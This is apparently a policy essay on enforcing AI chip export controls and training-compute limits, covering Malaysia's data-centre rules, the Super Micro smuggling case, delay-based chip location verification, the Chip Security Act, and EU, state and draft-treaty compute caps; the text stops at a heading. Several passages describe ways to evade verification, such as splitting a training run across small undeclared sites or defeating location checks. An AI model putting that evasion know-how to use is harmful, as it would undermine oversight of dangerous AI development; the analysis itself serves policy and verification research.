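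Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to follow the American rule and promised to inform all 117 approved data-centre projects, as CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports. But he said Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports and could not "simply accuse" anyone. Malaysia will tell operators not to host, lease space to or serve the firms on the Entity List, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. This could restrict those firms more than the American listing does, because a company without a building or power cannot run the chips it already owns.

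Malaysia has promised enforcement but still lacks much of the information it needs. The trade ministry does not have details of the operators' Chinese customers because nobody had required operators to disclose them and most had signed confidentiality agreements. A planned law would make data centres declare their electricity use and their imports of US-controlled chips. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the government expects to bring the bill to parliament in 2027, so the law may not be in force when the 90 days run out in February.

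Neither Singapore nor Malaysia has told its companies to defy Washington, as several European governments did in 1982 over a Soviet gas pipeline. Both countries need American chips and have no substitute of the same quality. The Commerce Department also says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and additions to the Entity List. Cooperation can be quite reliable while the two countries depend on American chips, but it would weaken if Chinese chips became good enough for the region's data centres. The new licences give operators a reason to try Chinese chips.

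### China

Beijing has also limited the licensed trade. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, attributes the small number of H200 sales to China's failure to authorise imports. This fits China's long-standing policy of technological self-reliance. A Chinese company can therefore be named on an American licence and still be unable to take delivery.

China also influences American enforcement. BIS suspended its Affiliates Rule during trade talks with Beijing, and according to Trump, concern about China's reaction may have delayed the listing of Megaspeed. The Korea Times reports that Washington has also held off adding the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT to the Entity List.

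The February deadline will leave Chinese AI companies under pressure from both governments. A company that loses its rented servers in Malaysia and cannot get Beijing's permission to import H200s will have to make do with domestic chips, find an operator with a licence or pay a smuggler.

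## Checking where a chip is

In the Super Micro case, auditors saw only what the buyer's helpers showed them, which prosecutors say was a warehouse of dummy servers. Location verification is a technical check that a chip is where its owner says it is. It uses evidence from the working chip instead of a sticker or a lease. The leading proposal is to time how long a chip takes to answer a message. GPS is unsuitable because its signals often fail to get through data centre walls, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* warns that they can be faked.

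### Timing a reply

Researchers call this delay-based location verification, and it has five steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key, a number that never leaves the chip, and keeps a matching public key that can check the chip's signature.
2. A "landmark" server, which the regulator trusts and whose position it knows, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
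4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. Only that chip could have produced it, and only after the number arrived, so nobody could have prepared the answer beforehand.
5. The server converts the time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

A signal travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond. If a server sends a chip a message and receives the reply 10 ms later, the signal had at most 5 ms to travel each way, so the chip must be within about 1,000 km of the server. Each additional millisecond of delay adds about 100 km to that radius.

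The chip is usually much closer than that, because cables take detours, routers delay traffic and the chip needs time to sign. These delays can only make a chip appear farther away than it is. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is close, but a slow reply does not prove that it is far away, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. A workable rule has to require owners to prove that a chip is not in China through a fast enough reply, or face an investigation.

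The reply time a regulator should require depends on where the server is. The southern tip of China's Hainan island is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a Singapore server within 10 ms cannot be there. But Bangkok is only about 830 km from the nearest part of China's Yunnan province, and a chip just across that border could in principle answer a Bangkok server in a little over 8 ms. In that case the regulator would have to require a faster reply or put a server closer to the data centre. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* reports locating a B200 to within a radius of 79 km in an area with many servers, and an older Nvidia chip, the V100, whose nearest reliable server was farther away, to within 298 km.

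With several servers, the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes statistical methods that compare the measured delays with past traffic and pick the most likely location. These can locate the chip more precisely, but they assume the network is behaving normally, whereas the circles depend only on how fast a signal can travel.

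The method works only once an operator has installed the chip, switched it on and connected it. Avellar and Grunewald note that it cannot detect diversion while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Company-1's logistics firm allegedly repacked servers and sent them straight to China, so a landmark server would have received no reply from them, rather than a suspicious one.

That silence would have been suspicious only if Company-1 had a deadline for switching the servers on. With a 30-day deadline, the $510 million of servers that allegedly left in about three weeks would all have been gone before the first was overdue. The missed deadline would still have given Super Micro a good reason to stop the next shipment.

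Some chips will stop responding to location checks for innocent reasons, such as hardware failure. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which had to replace about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, about 360 of Company-1's roughly 80,000 chips would fail each year, so an operator could hardly blame faulty hardware if tens of thousands stopped responding.

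Someone with enough skill and money can defeat a location check. At Epoch's mark-up, a $30,000 chip sells for $15,000 to $30,000 more in China, so defeating the check would have to cost at least that much per chip to remove the profit. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governments should therefore ask for hardware that is tamper-evident, so that interference leaves signs, rather than tamper-proof. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard.

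### The H100 prototype and Nvidia's software

Engineers have already built a rudimentary version of location verification for the H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says companies already use the technology commercially. A successful demonstration does not show how well the check would work against an owner who tried to cheat.

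Nvidia's own version began as a tool for running data centres. In December 2025 Nvidia described an optional program that customers install themselves and that reports each chip's temperature, power use and errors to a dashboard. The program can read a chip's settings but not change them, and Nvidia said it would publish the code. In May 2026 Nvidia made the program generally available for free under the name Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia said then that it also collects signed measurements from each chip, daily or on demand, and compares them with the expected values to confirm that the chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered.

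The signed check works on Blackwell chips, such as the B200, and on the newer Vera Rubin, but not on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Nvidia's service therefore offers no signed proof of identity for the chip in the prototype, the chips that Hsu bought, or the H200s that BIS licensed for China.

Nvidia's monitoring software was optional at first. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it was unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline it. In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began to require it of Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia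 adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026).

Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips, which is not many more than Company-1 alone is thought to have ordered. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said when the new requirement starts or exactly how auditors will confirm a location. Nvidia also plans to inspect equipment after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who do not comply.

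Cost is a weak reason to delay. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware at under $1 million and a network of landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, using figures from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. For a million chips, the servers would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year. Even $12.5 million a year is about a tenth of BIS's enforcement budget, and chipmakers could pay it. The estimates leave out the cost of the agents who would have to follow up when a chip failed the check.

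### Inspections, random returns and auditors

Avellar and Grunewald compare the timing check with several other methods that they think governments could introduce within about a year. A high effectiveness rating means that state-backed buyers, companies hiding behind shell firms and professional brokers would find the method difficult to evade. A medium rating means that a sophisticated violator could evade it, and a low rating means that a moderately resourced one could. They based the ratings on their own judgement, not on tests.

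| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access to the owner's premises or data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based location check | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Random return request | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Inspection by fixed video camera | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
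| Audit of the seller's know-your-customer checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Check of export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |

The high rating for site visits looks generous after the Super Micro indictment, which also alleges that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to get the names of the staff they will meet in advance, look for tampered labels and test whether the machines work. Inspectors also need a list of what should be at the site, but export filings record only what a company has received over the years, and most foreign data centres do not have to keep an inventory for BIS.

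Inspectors who visit only declared sites can miss undeclared ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, relied heavily on such visits in the 1980s and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. Export officers have an easier task in one respect, because they know roughly how many chips a buyer received. They can tell that 10,000 are missing without finding where in China they ended up.

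Auditors can inspect chips by video instead of travelling to the data centre. The IAEA already monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating housings, and a data centre could install fixed cameras that each film another camera, so that interference with one is recorded by another. Where that is impractical, an employee can carry a camera through the building while an auditor chooses which racks to open. Software can now generate convincing live video, so the auditor has to make requests the employee could not have predicted, such as holding up a code that the auditor has just read out.

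In a random return request, BIS would draw serial numbers and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would examine it and send it back. An owner whose chip was in China would struggle to deliver it in that time. The requests should cause little disruption, because data centres already swap out failed chips and BIS could lend a replacement from a reserve. But BIS would first have to build a registry of who owns which chip, and the embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

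A small random sample is enough to detect large losses. If 5% of a fleet is missing, the chance that 60 random requests all land on chips that are still there is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. So 60 requests will find at least one missing chip about 95% of the time, almost regardless of the fleet's size. In an order of 80,000 chips, 5% is 4,000 chips, worth about $120 million at $30,000 each.

| Share of the fleet missing | Requests for a 95% chance of finding a missing chip |
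|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Prosecutors allege that most of Company-1's servers went to China, so five requests would probably have exposed the diversion. A small diversion is much harder to find. If 1% of the fleet is missing, 60 requests will miss the diversion more than half the time. The same arithmetic applies to an inspector who reads serial numbers on site, provided that the inspector, rather than the host, chooses the racks and does so at random.

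BIS has about 300 enforcement positions, too few to do much of this checking itself. Avellar and Grunewald propose that it accredit private auditors, which it does not yet do, to carry out inspections, lead video walkthroughs and review sellers' customer checks. Given the results in Gujarat, I think BIS should assign these auditors at random and pay them from a common fund. Malaysia might also accept a local auditor more readily than an American official, though a local company could influence the auditor more easily.

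The methods are most useful together. The timing check can run continuously at low cost, and a chip that stops responding can trigger a video inspection or a visit. This would also help BIS decide where to use its limited site visits.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of location check. A bipartisan group introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and that July the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, days after the Super Micro indictment, as ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports.

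On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the Chip Security Act needed, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the act had changed very little. It was likely to become law because Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, but Congress had not yet passed this one.

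The bill requires less than its supporters' talk of tracking suggests. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them. The department could choose a timing check, but it could also accept periodic audits at the buyer's site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations as another option, but these would do little to stop a reseller willing to lie. According to ZDNet Korea, the committee's version also lets a company's existing security practices count and allows the department to waive some requirements if they would harm American competitiveness.

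Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice. The objection is sound, because Company-1's helpers allegedly had time to prepare their dummies, and the sampling calculations don't hold if the owner knows which chips the inspector will ask for. The Commerce Department could fix this in its regulations without another vote in Congress.

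The committee's text applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so it may not cover chips that are already abroad and stay with the same owner. If the law passes this December, the department could wait until December 2027 to impose the requirement, and smugglers could ship many chips in the meantime.

### Backdoors and kill switches

The chip industry has made two objections to the bill, that the technology may not work and that it could make chips less secure.

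The objection that location verification may be infeasible has become hard to sustain. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". By the end of November Nvidia was requiring foreign customers to install such software.

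Nvidia's security objection is to a different device, hardware that would let somebody disable a chip remotely without the owner's consent. In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, its chief security officer argued that hackers or a hostile government could find the switch and use it against hospitals or air-traffic systems. He compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found serious flaws. But he accepted optional software that the user controls.

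A location check does not need a kill switch. The server identifies the chip and measures how long it took to answer, and the chip can keep working whatever the result. Still, Nvidia has some reason to fear that a location requirement will lead to a kill switch requirement. According to IAPS's proposal, regulators might one day use location data to lock chips remotely, once the hardware allowed it. The bill introduced in May 2025 also left open the possibility of kill switches, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. The version that passed the House committee does not require remote shutdown, but it does not prohibit it either. Congress could address Nvidia's objection by adding a prohibition to the same law.

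China's government raised a similar complaint in the summer of 2025, after Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, as PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia* reports. It also demanded documents about what it claimed was a way to shut the chip down remotely, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Nvidia denied that the chip had any such feature.

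The accusation may have been a bargaining tactic, since Beijing also wanted Chinese firms to buy domestic chips. But two months earlier, American legislators had proposed tracking chips, so Chinese buyers had reason to worry. The committee's text also appears to cover chips that BIS licenses for China. Beijing could forbid Chinese companies to respond to an American landmark server, and they would have to give up the chips or break one country's rules.

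Privacy is a smaller problem if the system collects only what it needs. A timing check does not require anyone to read a customer's data or model. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says it can work without government surveillance, and a chipmaker could run the servers and report only failures to BIS. But a complete list of chip locations would reveal how much computing power each company and country has, and where. An operator may reasonably want to know who can see that list and how long they will keep it.

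Fleet Intelligence collects far more than a chip's location, including how hard the chip is working. Nvidia has addressed some of the distrust by letting customers inspect the program's code. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. That protects customers, but it also means that Nvidia will not automatically see where smuggled chips are.

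### Which checks owners would accept

Operators have already accepted monitoring that helps them run their business. Lambda, an American cloud company, tested Fleet Intelligence early and praised its warnings of failing hardware. But owners who install it voluntarily have the least to hide, so their willingness is weak evidence that the companies that most need checking would accept it too.

Those companies will accept a check only if they lose something by refusing. Nvidia can stop selling to them. Jensen Huang told senators in December that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sale list after inspectors could not get access to some shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Being cut off would not deter a front company that plans a single purchase, so a seller could ask for a large deposit and return it only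 after location checks have placed the chips at the declared address for a year.

The timing check is probably the easiest for honest owners to accept, because it requires no visits, no server downtime and no handover of hardware. Random returns take a few chips out of use for a few days. A company with 80 chips might resent that, though one with 80,000 would barely notice. Site visits are the hardest to accept, because they let American officials into a building full of other companies' machines and may need the host government's consent. Singapore's prime minister has offered to help with such checks, but a government that rejected the American rule could refuse.

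BIS could also reward operators whose chips reliably respond to location checks, for example with quicker licences. For a Singaporean firm with no Chinese customers, this would offset some of the disadvantage against Google and Microsoft that the November rule created. The firm would then have a commercial reason to want the checks, even if it doubted the US government's right to demand them.

The timing check is easy to accept because it reveals nothing about who rents the chips, but this also limits its use. A data centre in Johor could pass every location check while renting far more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company.

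## Limits on training compute in law and in treaty proposals

A location check shows where a chip is, but rules on training depend on what the chip computes and for how long. The EU and California already impose duties on developers whose models take a lot of compute to train, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. None of these laws forbids training a larger model, and no binding cap on training compute appears to exist anywhere.

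The existing limits are voluntary. In September 2026 six American technology companies signed an accord on superintelligence with President Trump, but Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* says nothing in it legally compels them to change their behaviour. Anthropic has also set itself limits, which it can lift. On 30 November it put off training its next model by at least six weeks. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop later ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

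### The EU threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act covers any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever it trained the model, so a developer can lawfully avoid these duties only by not offering the model there.

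Under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will cross it, so it may have to report a very large run before finishing it. The notification must state the estimated compute and how the developer calculated it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than expected for that much compute, but the duties apply until the Commission agrees.

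Developers can estimate training compute from the hardware or from the model. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the running time and by the useful operations each chip performs per second. For an ordinary language model, the other method is roughly

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 250 billion parameters trained on 7 trillion tokens takes about 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. A developer that wanted to hide part of a run would have to falsify both its hardware records and its description of the model so that they still agreed.

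The Commission has anticipated some simpler ways around the compute threshold. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a large model and uses it to produce a smaller one. The smaller model's total must include the compute used to train the large one, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a developer if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if it is as capable as the leading ones.

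Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties in full, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act lets the Commission demand documents, test models itself and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, probably far more than it would save by skipping the reports and tests. The chance of detection is harder to judge, because the Commission learns of most training runs from the developers.

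In July 2025, Meta, then a leading publisher of open models, refused to sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to show that they obey the Act. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta must still obey the Act, and must now prove that it does in some other way that the Commission finds adequate.

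### California, New York and Illinois

The main duties in California and New York apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, a compute threshold ten times the EU's. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that is very similar in scope and substance, according to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Developers offer their models nationwide, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard.

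| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Report of a serious safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

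Illinois is the first state to require audits, but only of developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The maximum penalty for a first violation is 0.2% of that revenue. If an audit cost $2 million, a developer that skipped it and paid the maximum first fine would save $1 million, even if the state was certain to catch it. The fine alone therefore gives developers little reason to comply, though a well-known company might do so to avoid the publicity.

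The developer also hires its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before researchers changed the system. A large contract makes the auditor more dependent on its client. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the reports will reveal much. He says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another that it actually follows.

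Employees are more likely than outside auditors to know about a training run their company has not disclosed. Illinois requires confidential channels for employees to raise safety concerns and protects those who do, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Those protections start in January 2027, a year before the first audits.

### What 10^25 FLOP takes

In a real training run an H100 often waits for data or for other chips, so 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its top speed on 16-bit numbers, is a reasonable working figure. Ten thousand such chips perform 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second, and

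10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The table extends the calculation to other clusters. It assumes that a chip costs $30,000 and draws 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling.

| Chips | Purchase price | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $3 million | 0.13 MW | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
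| 1,000 | $30 million | 1.3 MW | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | $300 million | 13 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | $3 billion | 130 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

A developer that wants to cross the EU threshold within a month needs about 10,000 chips, and a $300 million purchase leaves records with the seller, the bank and customs. The power company will also notice a new customer that draws 13 megawatts. But this evidence shows only that somebody could have trained a large model, since the same chips might have spent the month answering users' questions. Electricity use over time offers a further clue, because a training run tends to keep its chips busy day and night while demand from users rises and falls. An operator that does both kinds of work in one building can make this pattern harder to detect.

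A developer can rent chips instead of buying them. Ten thousand chips for 29 days comes to about 6.9 million chip-hours, which would cost $14 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The cloud company's bill is then the best evidence, and it is particularly useful for showing that a tenant did not cross a compute threshold. Even at its top speed on 8-bit numbers, about twice the 16-bit rate, an H100 would need 1.4 million hours to reach 10^25 FLOP, so a tenant who has paid for one million H100-hours cannot have crossed that threshold with them. The tenant could still have rented from several companies under different names, so regulators would need to combine the bills and know who owned each customer.

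### A draft treaty with a cap

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed that governments ban all training above an agreed amount of compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a much more detailed draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that believes AI far more capable than humans could kill everyone. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades.

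| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with advance report, written approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without oversight |

The cap of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the EU threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than that by mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used about three times as much. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and to leave a margin in case algorithms improved. They describe their figures as guesses that need further study.

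Under the draft, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data for any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, so each government could block a commercially valuable project in the other country. The draft gives them this power because neither would trust the other to police itself, but a company would find it hard to see the decision as fair if a foreign inspector blocked its project.

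Every cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Their combined TPP is about 253,000, roughly a fiftieth of what a foreign data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence under the November 2026 rule. At the training speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the cap.

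A country that broke the treaty would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions at first, and other governments could eventually act to disrupt its AI projects. A fine would hardly deter a government that expected to gain a decisive military or economic lead, so the draft relies on other countries finding the project in time to stop it. To encourage countries to join, the draft would let members go on making chips and running existing models under supervision, while other countries would have trouble buying chips or the machines that make them.

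### Finding hidden training

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks for inspectors: confirming that owners are using their declared chips as they claim, and making sure that nobody is using undeclared ones. It recommends several independent methods for each task, so that one failure does not defeat the whole system.

Both start with a chip register. Under the MIRI draft, countries would have 120 days to list the location, type and serial number of every chip in a covered cluster, and would update the list at least every 90 days after that. They would give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until an inspector certified their destruction, so an owner could not report working chips as scrap and take them elsewhere. Monitoring at the factories would add new chips to the register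 before anyone could divert them.

Inspectors would then visit the declared sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that they check chip identifiers, activity logs and training records. It compares these visits with inspections under nuclear arms treaties, which were limited in number and followed strict procedures for counting particular weapons. Location verification could reduce the number of visits needed to confirm that chips have not moved.

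Checking the training itself is harder. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. An inspector can ask for two consecutive checkpoints, along with the code and data that the developer says produced the second from the first, and then rerun that part of the training on chips the inspector controls. If the result differs from the second checkpoint by more than small rounding differences, the developer has misdescribed the training. The inspector should choose which parts to rerun at random, after the training has taken place.

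Repeating the work confirms that the declared run happened, but the chips may also have done undeclared work. Inspectors therefore have to compare the declared work with the chips' total running time and power use. They could also limit a data centre to slower cables between its chips. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, so the data centre could still serve users but would be poorly suited to training.

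Chips could eventually report their own activity, but Scher and colleagues expect that mechanisms secure enough for rival governments to trust would take two to five years to develop. Until then, they propose keeping inspectors on site or having the chips switched off.

To find undeclared data centres, which none of these checks will detect, governments would rely on satellite images, power records, intelligence agencies and people who know about the project. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. These are their judgements, since nobody has tested how well a state could hide an AI data centre from a determined search.

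Those judgements imply that their own cap could be broken without detection. A cluster of 1,000 chips, the size they are unsure about finding, can reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days and 10^25 in 289 days. A lower cap forbids more of the dangerous training, but smaller clusters can break it. Chips for such clusters are already outside official control. By Epoch's median estimate, enough chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 to build about 660 clusters of 1,000.

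Governments have sometimes set limits based on what they could detect. Scher and colleagues note that the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere did not cover underground tests because they were hard to detect. Negotiators could likewise start with a training cap of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP and lower it as inspections improved.

Detection by whistleblowers depends less on the size of a cluster. Even a small secret project needs skilled researchers and engineers, and Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the most advanced work. Inspectors could interview them, and sudden unexplained absences might also raise suspicion. But people are more likely to come forward if they accept the cap and can leave the country safely. A researcher who thinks the cap is a foreign plot will feel no duty to report a violation, and one who works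 on a secret state project may risk prison by speaking out.

### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP to train now would take less than a cap of 10^24 FLOP after about 2.1 years. After five years it would take 1/243 of the original compute, so about 41 chips could do in a month what now takes 10,000 chips a month.

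The rate is uncertain. Anson Ho and colleagues, whose 2024 study produced the estimate, found that the necessary compute halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. A tenfold margin would last 1.4 years if the halving time is 5 months and almost four years if it is 14. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues attribute a 7.2-fold saving to the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models. A cap might slow the trend somewhat if researchers need large training runs to test new ideas.

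A government that wants to keep a capability out of reach must therefore keep lowering its cap or stop the research. Lowering the cap would eventually mean monitoring ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible. Their draft would instead restrict research by banning work on more efficient training and better AI chips, and by limiting larger permitted runs to approved techniques. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Restricting research would also turn a rule about a few hundred data centres into one about what scientists may study and publish, which would give many more people a reason to reject it.

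The same trend weakens the EU threshold, though less dramatically. A developer can train a model as capable as last year's leading models while staying below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technology changes. In the meantime it can designate individual models, but only if it knows about them.

### Several sites, and work after training

A developer can also divide a run among data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) warns that sites with about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a run that an inspector would think impossible at any one of them. Two such sites could reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days if they lost no time exchanging data, or in 58 days at half that speed. The sites would have to exchange a great deal of data, and a network operator could notice the traffic. The developer can reduce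 the traffic by having the sites compare results less often, but this makes the run somewhat less efficient.

To close this route, the MIRI draft treats chips as one cluster if they have a fast enough connection or work together on the same task. BIS's rule on rented computing treats linked data centres similarly. Both definitions work only if somebody finds out that the sites are connected. A thousand chips split into groups of 16 would occupy 63 sites, and an inspector who did not know about the others would conclude that no single site had to register.

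A cap on training also leaves out the computing used to run a model afterwards. Since 2024 developers have improved results by letting a finished model work on a problem for longer before it answers, and an operator can run thousands of copies at once. A regulator that counts only training operations will miss these gains, but controls on the use of finished models would require closer monitoring of customers.

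Scher and colleagues thought this problem was manageable in August 2025 because existing AI systems did not obviously speed up AI research by much. That judgement already looks dated. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude now writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's systems. If finished models can help find better algorithms, a data centre that does no training can still help make the cap obsolete.

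Some AI companies have proposed limits that don't depend on counting operations. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (Rosario, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, so developers cannot get around the limit by using a better algorithm to reach the same result with less compute. But an inspector cannot read perplexity from a power meter or an invoice, and Pachocki has not said what the limit should be. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Inspectors would then have to monitor what the model was doing, a problem they also face with other finished models.

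### Enforceable or an invitation to secrecy

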